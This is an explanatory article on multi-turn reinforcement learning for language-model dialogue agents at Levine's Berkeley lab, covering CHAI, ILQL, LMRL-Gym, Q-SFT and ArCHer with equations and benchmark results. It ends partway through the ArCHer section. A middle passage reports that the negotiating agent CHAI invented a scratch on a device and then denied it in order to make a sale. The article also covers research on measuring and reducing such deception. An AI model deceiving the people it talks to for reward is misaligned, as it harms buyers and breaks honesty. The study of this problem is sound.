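# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for language model agents at Sergey Levine's Berkeley lab (RAIL)

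## Training for a whole conversation, and the lab's first dialogue agents

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a language model to maximize reward over a whole interaction rather than a single reply. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical score, the reward, instead of from examples of correct answers. Chatbot developers have mostly applied it one reply at a time. People or another model grade individual replies, and training makes highly graded replies more likely. This works for questions that one good answer settles, but less well for negotiating, tutoring or operating a phone, where success comes only after many steps and an early step may matter only because of what it makes possible later.

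The Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) is Sergey Levine's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, where Levine has taught since 2016, according to L4DC's conference biography *Sergey Levine*. Much of the lab's work concerns robots, and from 2022 on the group and its collaborators applied methods from that work to language models. Siddharth Verma led the paper on the negotiating agent CHAI, Charlie Snell led the one on ILQL, Marwa Abdulhai led the benchmark LMRL-Gym, Yifei Zhou led ArCHer, and Hao Bai and Zhou led the papers on the phone agents DigiRL and Digi-Q. Joey Hong wrote a series of dialogue papers with Levine, most of them also with the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan. Aviral Kumar is a senior author of ArCHer, DigiRL and Digi-Q. Kumar (2023) lists Levine as doctoral adviser in a curriculum vitae, and has since become an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University,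 according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aviral Kumar 2024 Early Career Fellow*.

### One sale, turn by turn

Suppose a language model is selling a used bicycle for 100 dollars, and a buyer offers 60. The model could reply that the price is firm, or it could ask when the buyer needs the bicycle. Someone grading only that one reply would probably prefer the firm one, because it defends the full price and the question earns nothing. But suppose that three in ten buyers pay 100 dollars after the firm reply and the rest walk away. Suppose also that most buyers answer the question by saying they need a bicycle that evening, so the model can offer to meet at six o'clock for 90 dollars, and eight in ten end up buying at that price. With these invented numbers, the firm reply brings in an average of 30 dollars per buyer, and the question brings in 72.

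In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* in this sale is the advertisement and the conversation so far, which is all the information the model has. An *action* is the model's next message, and an action together with the buyer's response makes one *turn*. The *policy* is the rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next messages, so here it is the language model itself. The *reward* is the sale price at the end of the conversation and zero for every earlier turn. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier messages deserve credit or blame for that final reward.

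The *Q-value* of an action is the expected future reward after taking it, so the firm reply has a Q-value of 30 and the question has a Q-value of 72. The *value* of a state is the expected future reward before the model has chosen an action. If the policy picks each reply half the time, the value is 51. The *advantage* is the Q-value minus the value, which is 21 for the question and -21 for the firm reply. Given these numbers, a training algorithm would make the question more likely. In practice it has to estimate them, using a network called the *critic*.

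There are two main ways to give a critic its training targets. One is the *Monte Carlo return*, the reward that actually followed in a recorded conversation. Imagine a recording in which the seller asked the question, learned that the buyer was in a hurry, and then lost the sale by insisting on 100 dollars. The Monte Carlo return of the question is zero, although the question was a good move and the mistake came afterwards. The other way is the *Bellman backup*, also called temporal-difference learning, which looks only one step ahead:

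$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\, V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state, and $\gamma$ a discount factor at or just below 1. If the critic has learned from other recordings that a hurried buyer is worth 80 dollars, the question in the failed conversation gets a target of 0 + 80. If a fifth of buyers instead say there is no rush, a state worth 40 dollars, the targets average 72. The backup has joined the good opening of one conversation to the good ending of another. Researchers call this stitching, and it is the main reason to prefer Bellman backups when the recorded sellers were mediocre. The drawback is that the target includes one of the critic's own estimates, so an error in one estimate spreads to others.

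*Filtered behavior cloning* uses no critic. It keeps only the most successful recordings and trains the model to imitate them. This is stable and takes little compute, but it fails badly in the bicycle example. The highest sale prices all come from the three buyers who accepted the firm reply, so filtering discards the conversations with the seven who left, and the model learns to be firm.

*Offline* training uses a fixed set of recorded interactions, while *online* training collects new ones as it goes. A sales agent trained online therefore needs real or simulated buyers to talk to. *On-policy* methods update the model only on conversations that its current version produced. PPO and GRPO, the two most widely used methods, are both on-policy; PPO normally trains a critic, while GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from conversations produced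 by earlier versions or other speakers. Learning from logs of human sellers is therefore always off-policy, but an online method can be off-policy too if it keeps learning from its old conversations.

### CHAI: a critic for GPT-2's suggestions

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a seller much like this one entirely offline. Their data came from CraigslistBargain, a collection of 6,682 Craigslist ads, with conversations in which pairs of online workers played buyer and seller. Either side can send messages or make a formal offer, and the negotiation ends when the other side accepts or rejects the offer. The reward for a sale is ten times the sale price divided by the list price, so selling at three quarters of the list price gives a reward of 7.5. The reward for a rejection is −20.

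GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, generates the language. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned its medium-sized version on the negotiation transcripts, with each price replaced by a placeholder. The critic is a much smaller network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It takes the price, the type of move, and averages of GPT-2's internal representations of the conversation with and without a candidate reply, and outputs a single Q-value.

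When the buyer writes something, GPT-2 generates five possible replies and the program draws five possible prices. In training, the prices lie between 70 and 100 percent of the last price offered, which roughly matches how the human sellers behaved. Pairing each reply with each price gives 25 candidates, which the critic scores. Always taking the top candidate made the conversations repetitive, so CHAI picks one at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability (proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the score).

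CHAI doesn't use reinforcement learning to change GPT-2's weights. Earlier dialogue agents that trained against a simulated human could drift into unintelligible language that scored well. CHAI largely avoids this because every sentence still comes from an ordinary language model. But this also limits how good its replies can be, since the critic can only choose among five that GPT-2 proposes.

### Why the critic overrates sentences it has never seen

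In Q-learning, the Bellman backup values the next state at the highest Q-value of any action available there. With language, the available actions include every possible string of words, but the data contain the outcome of only one per state. The critic's Q-values for the rest are guesses, some too low and some too high, and taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

If the critic rates a garbled sentence about the bicycle at 150 dollars, more than any sale could bring, the maximum returns 150 and the backup writes it into the estimate for the preceding message. Further backups spread the error to earlier messages. An online agent would eventually say the garbled sentence, lose the buyer and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the sentence during training, so it gets no such correction.

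Verma and colleagues' basic remedy is *proposal sampling*. Instead of searching over all strings, the backup takes the maximum over a handful of replies $a_1, \dots, a_N$ from a distribution $\mu$, which combines GPT-2's sentences with the price range above:

$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \mu}\left[\max_i \bar{Q}(s', a_i)\right]$$

$\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, a common way to keep the training targets steady. Because the fine-tuned GPT-2 imitates the human sellers, its sentences resemble ones whose outcomes are in the critic's training data. Taking the maximum over five plausible sentences still overestimates the value, but much less than taking it over every possible string. To save computing time, the team generated five replies for each recorded step in advance and reused them throughout training.

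A variant called CHAI-CQL adds a penalty from conservative Q-learning, a method that Kumar, Levine and two co-authors had published in 2020:

$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{data}})\right)$$

The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest Q-value in the state. Minimizing the whole expression therefore lowers the critic's highest score and raises its score for the reply the human seller gave. If the human's reply already has the highest score, the two terms nearly cancel. This makes the method somewhat too cautious, because it lowers the scores of replies that are better than anything in the data along with those of bad replies. A third variant, CHAI-BRAC, learns a policy for proposing prices and penalizes that policy for departing from the human pattern.

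### Haggling with simulated and human buyers

The researchers tested each seller in 200 negotiations against each of five simulated buyers. The buyers and the strongest rival sellers came from a system that He He and colleagues built in 2018. That system sorts every sentence into hand-designed categories such as "greeting" or "counter-offer", uses reinforcement learning to choose the next category, and then retrieves a matching sentence. Another rival seller, from Mike Lewis and colleagues in 2017, generates its text directly, as CHAI does. Revenue in the table is the sale price as a fraction of the list price, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

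| Seller | Deals closed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI-CQL | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI, proposal sampling only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI-BRAC | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| He and colleagues, rewarded for conversation length | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| He and colleagues, rewarded for fairness | 72.8% | 0.54 |
| He and colleagues, rewarded for price | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| Lewis and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0.28 |
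| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |

CHAI tripled the revenue of plain GPT-2. This comparison is the most informative one, because both systems use the same model to generate sentences and differ only in the critic and the handling of prices. CHAI-CQL also closed significantly more deals than the best hand-engineered seller, but the difference in revenue was nowhere near significant (p = 0.946). Dividing revenue by the share of deals closed gives an average sale price of about 76 percent of the list price for CHAI-CQL and about 82 percent for the hand-engineered seller. CHAI-CQL therefore earned similar revenue by closing more deals at lower prices, and it did so without needing anyone to design the categories by hand.

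The averages also hide differences between buyers. Two of the five buyers follow fixed rules, and the fairness-trained seller clearly beat CHAI-CQL against both, with revenues of 0.70 and 0.59 compared with 0.51 and 0.49. It fell behind overall mainly because it closed no deals with the buyer that had the same fairness training. CHAI's advantage over the hand-engineered sellers was its consistency across buyers, though all five buyers came from one family of programs. Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice among CHAI's three variants matters far less than combining a language model with a critic. That seems right, but all three variants take their sentences from GPT-2, so the test cannot show how badly Q-learning would have done without those proposals.

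The choice of reward affected the results at least as much as the choice of algorithm. In a smaller test of 50 negotiations per version, the version of CHAI rewarded only for price closed a deal in 34 percent of them, with revenue of 0.29. Adding the penalty for rejection raised these figures to 66 percent and 0.51, and a heavier penalty raised them to 90 percent and 0.68.

Sixteen volunteers then negotiated twice with each of three agents and rated them from 1 to 5. CHAI scored 3.91 for coherence, compared with 2.66 for plain GPT-2 and 2.47 for He and colleagues' hand-engineered, price-trained seller. For human-likeness, the scores were 3.47, 2.50 and 2.13, respectively. CHAI and GPT-2 scored similarly for fluency. The study used the version of CHAI with proposal sampling only, and the seller it was compared with was the weakest of He and colleagues' three in simulation. The ratings don't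 measure how much money the agents brought in.

### Nothing in the reward about truth

In one conversation with a human buyer, CHAI was selling a wireless access point advertised as new. Asked about damage, CHAI said the device had a small scratch on the front, which the advertisement did not mention and CHAI had invented. When the buyer's offers dropped, it called the condition excellent. The buyer pointed out the contradiction, and CHAI answered that the device was not scratched. The device sold for 35 dollars. CHAI's critic was trained only on prices, so it rated such statements only by their effect on the sale. Verma and colleagues write that without further terms in the objective, "there is no reason for CHAI to be truthful". They expected that better reward design could fix this more directly than choosing different training text.

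Three years later, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, again including Levine, tried such a reward in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further from the truth a listener's beliefs are after a conversation than before it. A language model estimates those beliefs. The measure had a 0.79 correlation with human ratings of deception, higher than the four other measures they tried. They used PPO to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to reduce misalignment in a task where a seller persuades someone to view a house. The trained model scored 0.11, which is 77.6 percent lower than the 0.49 scored by the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model.

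Task reward was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, and reward does vary widely between conversations, but the more honest seller still lost about a quarter of its reward. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered conversations reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept reward almost unchanged, at 0.52. Verma and colleagues were right that a reward can target honesty directly, but supervised fine-tuning achieved much of the same improvement with fewer resources.

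### From recorded to imagined conversations

CHAI needed thousands of human negotiations, and few tasks have a dataset like that. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the data instead. Given a description of a task, GPT-3.5 first lists the kinds of people the agent might meet. It then writes conversations between the agent and these people, some successful and some not, and revises them to be more realistic, for example so that a customer doesn't state every preference in the opening line. A much smaller GPT-2 agent learns offline from the revised conversations using ILQL, which estimates values for individual tokens. ILQL comes from *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022).

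Acting as a travel agent for 50 simulated customers, the small model eventually recommended the right activity 86 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 itself did so 82 percent of the time, a difference of two customers. The small model's first recommendation was right far more often, 44 percent of the time against 18, and its messages were about a third as long. Twelve human users also preferred it to GPT-3.5 on every question, both for travel advice and for explanations of technical concepts. They rated it much higher than agents that only imitated the imagined conversations, but the researchers had picked difficult situations for that comparison, where they expected imitation to fail.

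A year later, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) provided a better test of that point. It started from 1,017 real conversations in which one person asked another to donate up to two dollars to charity. A language model given a finished conversation is good at spotting where the persuader went wrong. It rewrote those messages, a second model continued the conversation from there, and a LLaMA-7B agent learned offline from the old and new conversations together. Over 400 simulated conversations, the agent raised 85 cents on average, compared with 51 for filtered imitation of the same regenerated data. The paper's explanation, as in the bicycle example, is that an agent trained only on successes is too optimistic about reluctant donors. Fifteen human users gave the trained agent 57 cents and a prompted GPT-3.5 agent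 51, but the results varied too much for that gap to mean much.

By 2025 the strongest models were available only through paid interfaces that did not allow this kind of training. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) returns to a setup close to CHAI's, in which a small critic trained offline guides an unmodified language model. The critic is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it estimates the probability of reaching any described outcome, not just the expected reward. Before each message, GPT-4 writes a plan and describes two good and two bad outcomes that might follow. The critic estimates the probability of each, and GPT-4 may then revise the plan.

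With simulated donors, this approach raised 87 cents on average, compared with 54 for GPT-4 with ordinary reasoning prompts and 78 for a method that simulates 30 possible continuations before each move. A critic that gave only an overall chance of success raised 53, no better than prompting. GPT-4 raised 61 when it chose among five plans without revising any. The trained agents in the comparison ran on GPT-2, and the authors concede that the difference in model size limits what the comparison can show. They also write that their work offers no safeguard against harmful persuasion.

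The sequel, *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with ByteDance, trains one model to act as a critic by predicting in a short text how an interaction will go. The training targets are also texts, produced by a Bellman backup that merges the next step with the model's own summary of what follows. The same model uses the prediction to criticize and improve its own action, then learns to produce the improved action directly. On the retail half of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.42, against 0.32 with GRPO. The paper reports a 30 percent improvement over standard reinforcement learning, which holds for the small model, but with a 32-billion-parameter model the lead over PPO was smaller, at 0.56 against 0.52. The written critic predicted retail outcomes less well than a numerical one, explaining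 33 percent of the variation against 41 percent, but it is useful because the model can learn from the text what to change.

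## Values for single tokens: ILQL and the LMRL-Gym benchmark

ILQL (implicit language Q-learning) steers a sentence while the model is still writing it, whereas CHAI could only choose among complete sentences that GPT-2 had already written. ILQL's critic gives a Q-value to each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a critic can output a Q-value for every possible token at once, which is impossible for whole sentences.

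The state is now all the text so far, and the action is the next token. Most tokens are just added to the text. When the model produces the token that ends its turn, the other speaker responds, and only then can the model receive a reward.

### An optimistic critic

Snell and colleagues start from three copies of the smallest GPT-2. The first learns to imitate all the recorded text, good and bad, and serves as a model of the data, written $\pi_\beta$. The second is the critic, which has three small output networks called heads. Two heads estimate the Q-value of every possible next token, and one estimates the value V of the text so far. The third copy is a slowly updated version of the critic, like the one in CHAI, and supplies the lower of its two Q-values to counter overestimation.

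The Q heads learn from a Bellman backup:

$$L_Q = \left(r + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a)\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, $a$ the recorded next token, and $h'$ the text after it, including the other speaker's response if the turn has ended. The target contains no maximum over possible tokens, so a token that never appears in the data can't inflate it. But if V were just an average over the recorded tokens, the critic would only learn how well the recorded speakers did. ILQL therefore makes V optimistic, with a loss that Kostrikov, Levine and a co-author had introduced in 2021 for other kinds of tasks:

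$$L_V = \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right| u^2, \qquad u = \hat{Q}(h,a) - V(h)$$

$\hat{Q}$ comes from the slowly updated copy, and $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The squared error has weight $\tau$ when $\hat{Q}$ for the recorded token is above V, and $1-\tau$ when it is below. The V that minimizes this loss is called an *expectile*. If two equally frequent continuations are worth 0 and 1, V is 0.5 at $\tau = 0.5$, which is the ordinary average. At $\tau = 0.9$ it is 0.9, because the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. As $\tau$ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best continuation in the data.

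This optimism applies only to the agent's choices. The Q loss is an ordinary squared error, so Q still averages over the other speaker's possible responses. Filtered behavior cloning doesn't separate good choices from lucky responses, which is why it learned to be firm in the bicycle example.

The final term in the loss is the conservative penalty from CHAI-CQL. In ILQL its sum runs over the vocabulary instead of over sampled sentences, so it is exact and takes almost no extra computation. It lowers the Q-values of tokens that the recorded speakers didn't use. Without it, the critic could overrate an odd token to which the imitation model gives a small probability.

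### "The movie wasn't"

Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit of repeated backups with film reviews. In their example, good reviews tend to begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose that every recorded review with "was" is worth 6, while a quarter of those with "wasn't" are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0. Averaging gives "wasn't" a value of 2.5, so the agent chooses "was". With $\tau = 0.9$ the value is 7.5, so the agent writes "wasn't" and then picks the good continuation. With $\tau = 0.7$ the value is only 4.4, so the agent still chooses "was".

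Each backup passes the optimistic value estimates one token further back, so ILQL can combine good choices into long sequences. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 and changing nothing else gives the paper's *single-step RL* baseline, which estimates the value of each opening from how the recorded speakers usually continued.

The team built a dataset of Wordle games to bring out this difference. In Wordle a player has six guesses at a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. Only 9 percent of the games came from a strong player. Another 45.5 percent opened with the same two guesses as the strong player and then repeated them, and the rest came from a mediocre player. ILQL tended to rate the strong player's moves higher, while single-step RL tended to rate them lower. The difference was much smaller on games by real people, reconstructed from the colored squares they had posted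 on Twitter. ILQL averaged 2.13 wrong guesses, single-step RL 2.23 and filtered behavior cloning 2.38.

### Adjusting the probabilities

To write a reply, ILQL combines the imitation model with the critic:

$$\pi(a|h) \propto \pi_\beta(a|h)\, e^{\beta\left(Q(h,a)-V(h)\right)}$$

Suppose the imitation model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their advantages are −1 and +1. At $\beta = 1$ their weights become 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29 and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. At $\beta = 4$ the better token gets 99.9 percent. V is the same for both tokens and cancels out in the rescaling, so it only matters during training. The user can change $\beta$ without retraining, but high values make the text repetitive. In 282 of 289 comparisons, raters found sets of Reddit comments written at $\beta = 4$ more diverse than sets written at $\beta = 32$.

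The main test was Visual Dialogue, in which the agent asks questions about an image that only its partner can see. The agent loses a point for every turn until the conversation has narrowed down the image far enough. A second version of the reward also subtracts two points whenever the partner answers exactly "yes" or "no", so the agent must avoid questions that invite such answers. A third version extends this penalty to other short or uninformative answers.

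| Method | Standard reward | "Yes"/"no" penalty | Broader penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step RL | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered behavior cloning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitation of all the data | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL brought no improvement on the standard reward, for which the recorded questions were already close to the best possible. It helped when the reward no longer matched what the recorded speakers had been doing. Avoiding yes/no questions reduced the agent's performance only slightly, since it still scored −5.41 on the standard reward.

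Single-step RL accounts for most of the improvement over filtered behavior cloning under the "yes"/"no" penalty. Repeated backups added another 0.34, but Snell and colleagues reported the best result from twelve settings for ILQL but from only four for single-step RL. The 1.06 that repeated backups added under the broader penalty is more convincing. A version of CHAI also reached −5.57, though it took more than twice as long per conversation and was harder to tune. On this task, values for single tokens improved speed and reliability more than the final score.

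The team also trained a separate policy with *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher estimated advantage. With the same critic, this policy scored −5.96, and its results varied far more with the settings.

In a test on four million Reddit comments, ILQL learned from both toxic and harmless comments and produced no toxic ones in the automatic evaluation. A model that imitated only the harmless comments still produced some. Single-step RL did as well as ILQL. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised fine-tuning and needs two transformers to write each reply. It also propagates rewards back one token at a time, which becomes slow in long conversations.

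### Eight tasks for comparing algorithms

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks. Each of its eight tasks comes with recorded interactions for offline training and a simulated environment for online training and testing. Five are text games: a maze, a house in which the agent must carry stale food to the fridge (Text-Nav), Wordle, chess and chess endgames. The other three are conversations: Twenty Questions, Guess My City and Car Dealer, where a seller negotiates with one of three kinds of buyer.

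The maze is designed so that an offline agent can learn the full route to the goal only by joining pieces of different recorded walks. The researchers divided it into three parts and kept every recorded walk within one of them, so no recording leads from the far parts to the goal. The successful walks all began near the goal, so an algorithm that copies successes learns nothing about the rest of the maze.

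The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate 1,000 conversations for the guessing games. They fine-tuned smaller models on these and had them play each other to produce 100,000 more. One of these models also acts as the agent's partner during testing.

Scores range from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 for the best, with 50 as the average of the recorded data. All trained agents are versions of GPT-2. The Monte Carlo method trains its critic on Monte Carlo returns and then adjusts the imitation model's probabilities as ILQL does.

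| Task | Imitation | Filtered cloning | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| Text-Nav, position given | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 67.5 |
| Text-Nav, position hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 40.2 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
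| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

ILQL leads on both mazes and on Wordle, where stitching can improve most on the recorded games. On all three conversation tasks, plain Monte Carlo values beat it. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that Bellman backups are harder to scale to complex text. The loss is significant because Snell and colleagues had recommended ILQL for conversation.

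PPO, the only online method in the table, did best where exploration helped. It won 88 percent of the chess endgames, compared with 26 percent for imitation. An imitation model trained on PPO's games won about 40 percent, so better data explained only part of PPO's advantage. But PPO was unstable, and in the maze its performance sometimes rose and then collapsed.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the reinforcement learning algorithms outperform imitation across all tasks, but this holds only for the best reinforcement learning method on each task, chosen after the fact. ILQL and PPO both score below filtered cloning on Car Dealer, and PPO also does on Twenty Questions. Monte Carlo and PPO score below plain imitation in the maze with hidden positions. The chess comparison means little because none of the trained agents won a full game and the scores mostly reflect how many illegal moves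 they attempted.

Some of the scaled scores also don't match the raw scores in the paper's appendix. In Guess My City, the paper's formula converts ILQL's raw score of −12.5 to 81, not the reported 75. Monte Carlo still scores higher, but by about 6 points instead of 13. For filtered cloning, the formula gives 68 instead of 48. In the maze with hidden positions, GPT-4's raw score converts to 36 instead of 60, which puts GPT-4 below the average of the recorded data.

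### Simulated partners and real ones

GPT-4 received only instructions and a few examples, yet it beat every trained agent at both guessing games. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to the data for the simulated partners, which came from GPT-3.5, a closely related model. GPT-4 did badly at Wordle and chess, but those scores are for a 2023 model and don't apply to current ones.

The researchers say that simulated partners may behave very differently from people, and that the benchmark tests algorithms rather than the ability to talk to humans. Sixteen people rated sample conversations for naturalness and put about four in ten on the unnatural side, whether GPT or a trained agent had produced them. The simulated buyers can also be strangely compliant. In one conversation from the Car Dealer data, a buyer with a firm limit of 10,000 dollars agrees to pay 15,000 after the seller just repeats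 the price. An agent trained on such buyers may learn that repeating a price is an effective way to sell.

The essay *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* describes the same problem in teaching. A language model playing a student already understands the subject, so almost any explanation seems to work, and a tutor trained on such students never learns to explain well.

Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that this kind of training could produce systems for persuasion, manipulation and addictive engagement on a large scale. They say they designed the rewards to favor fairness and human interests. The Car Dealer task fits that description poorly, because the seller aims for a high price. In a sample conversation, the seller trained with Monte Carlo values refuses every request for a discount until a buyer with a $70,000 budget pays $75,000.

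### Do language models still rarely ask?

The abstract of *LMRL Gym* gives one reason for this training, which is that "even the best current LLMs rarely ask clarifying questions". Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2025) kept this claim in the version they published at ICML, a machine learning conference. GPT-4's success at the guessing games doesn't contradict it, because those games instruct the model to ask questions, while a user with an unclear request does not.

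In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized well over half of the ambiguous ones but also flagged many clear ones. When given only the question, they almost always answered it. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. But these were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

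Newer models behave differently when they have an explicit way to ask questions. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for questioning the user. In trials where the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked too much 38 percent of the time, while the Gemini models asked too little 31 percent of the time. In a coding example from *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-5 Coder identified the need to ask how to sort a list, whereas the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to ask that.

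The claim is therefore out of date as a general statement about leading models. Judging when a question is worth asking and which one to ask remains difficult. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting made models either ask about every query or ask vague questions. They instead trained models with a multi-turn form of GRPO. The reward for a question increases with how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and a separate bonus or penalty teaches the model when to ask. Abdulhai and colleagues had called for this kind of training, though Li, Wu and Meng used an on-policy method rather than a token-level critic. Experiments on financial questions in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) suggest that making good use of the reply matters at least as much as asking well.

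### Q-SFT: Q-values as probabilities

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) proposed an explanation for ILQL's weak results in conversation. A pretrained model already assigns sensible probabilities to possible next tokens. ILQL's critic keeps the model's internal representations but discards these probabilities, because its new heads start from random weights. The heads must then learn to predict numerical targets that keep changing, which is often unstable in large networks.

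Q-SFT instead stores Q-values in the token probabilities themselves. It first trains an imitation model $\pi_\beta$, as ILQL does. A second copy of the pretrained model, with probabilities $p$, then learns to maximize

$$w \log p(a|h) + \frac{1-w}{|A|-1}\sum_{a' \neq a} \log p(a'|h), \qquad w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{\bar{p}(a'|h')}{\pi_\beta(a'|h')}$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of $p$. Rewards are on a scale where their total never exceeds 1. If the weight $w$ were always 1, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When $w$ is lower, the recorded token gets less of the probability and the rest goes equally to all the others.

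Suppose a token follows a given text 40 percent of the time and has a Q-value of 0.5. Its learned probability $p$ is then about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dividing by 0.4 recovers the Q-value, which is why the backup has $\pi_\beta$ in the denominator. To write a reply, Q-SFT multiplies the imitation model's probabilities by $e^{\beta p}$. Hong and colleagues prove that, for all but negligible Q-values, $p$ lies between $\pi_\beta Q^*$ and $Q^*$, where $Q^*$ is the Q-value under the best possible policy. The critic therefore tends not to overestimate values, but it can badly underestimate good tokens that are rare in the data. A token with a Q-value of 0.9 that appears 1 percent of the time may score only about 0.009.

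On Twenty Questions, where the agent loses a point for each wrong question, Q-SFT averaged −13.1, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for supervised fine-tuning. Q-SFT also beat both methods on all six types of household task in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent sees in images and text, while ILQL mostly did worse than supervised fine-tuning. On Wordle, where Q-SFT and ILQL both started from random weights, Q-SFT was no better, at −2.11 against −2.08. With only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL on the larger versions of GPT-2. The last two results fit the explanation that ILQL makes poor use of what the model learned in pretraining.

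However, the comparison on Twenty Questions leaves out Monte Carlo values, a simpler method that had already beaten ILQL on that task in LMRL-Gym with a score of −13.9. Q-SFT improves on ILQL by 1.1 questions, but on Monte Carlo values by only 0.8.

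## Values for whole turns: ArCHer

ILQL learns a value for each token, which is slow when an interaction is long. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) report in *ArCHer* that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, while filtered behavior cloning took less than a day. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 10 tokens each, and the only reward comes at the end. Each Bellman backup moves information about that reward back one step, which is a turn for a turn-level critic and a token for a token-level critic. The turn-level critic therefore needs 20 successive backups to connect the opening message to the outcome, while the token-level critic needs 200.

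CHAI gave values to whole turns, but used them only to choose among replies suggested by a fixed language model. ArCHer (Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure) keeps the turn-level critic and uses it to train the language model itself. In its two-level hierarchy, the critic learns which replies lead to success, and the language model learns to produce those replies token by token.

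### One training cycle

The policy is GPT-2, first trained to imitate mediocre recorded play. The critic is a separate network built on RoBERTa, a language model designed for analyzing text rather than generating it. The critic estimates the Q-value of a complete reply and the value V of the interaction so far.

In most of the tasks, a cycle starts with the current policy playing 128 new games. The program stores every turn alongside those from earlier cycles, then updates the critic 50 times on random samples from the whole store. The Q-values learn from a Bellman backup over one turn:

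$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar{V}(s')\right)^2\right]$$

$D$ is the store, $a$ is a whole reply, and $s'$ is the interaction after the other side has responded. As in the earlier methods, a bar marks a slowly updated copy. To train V, the current policy $\pi$ writes fresh replies to the stored situations, and the critic scores them:

$$J_V = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\left(V(s) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

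This second step makes old data reusable. In the recorded bicycle sale, the seller learned that the buyer was in a hurry and then lost the sale by insisting on 100 dollars. Once the policy learns to offer an evening meeting instead, V for a hurried buyer goes up. The next backup raises the Q-value of the seller's earlier question without running the conversation again. Averaging over fresh replies also avoids the search for the best possible sentence.

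Finally, the program updates the policy three times. The policy again writes fresh replies to stored situations, and the advantage $A = Q - V$ serves as the reward for each reply:

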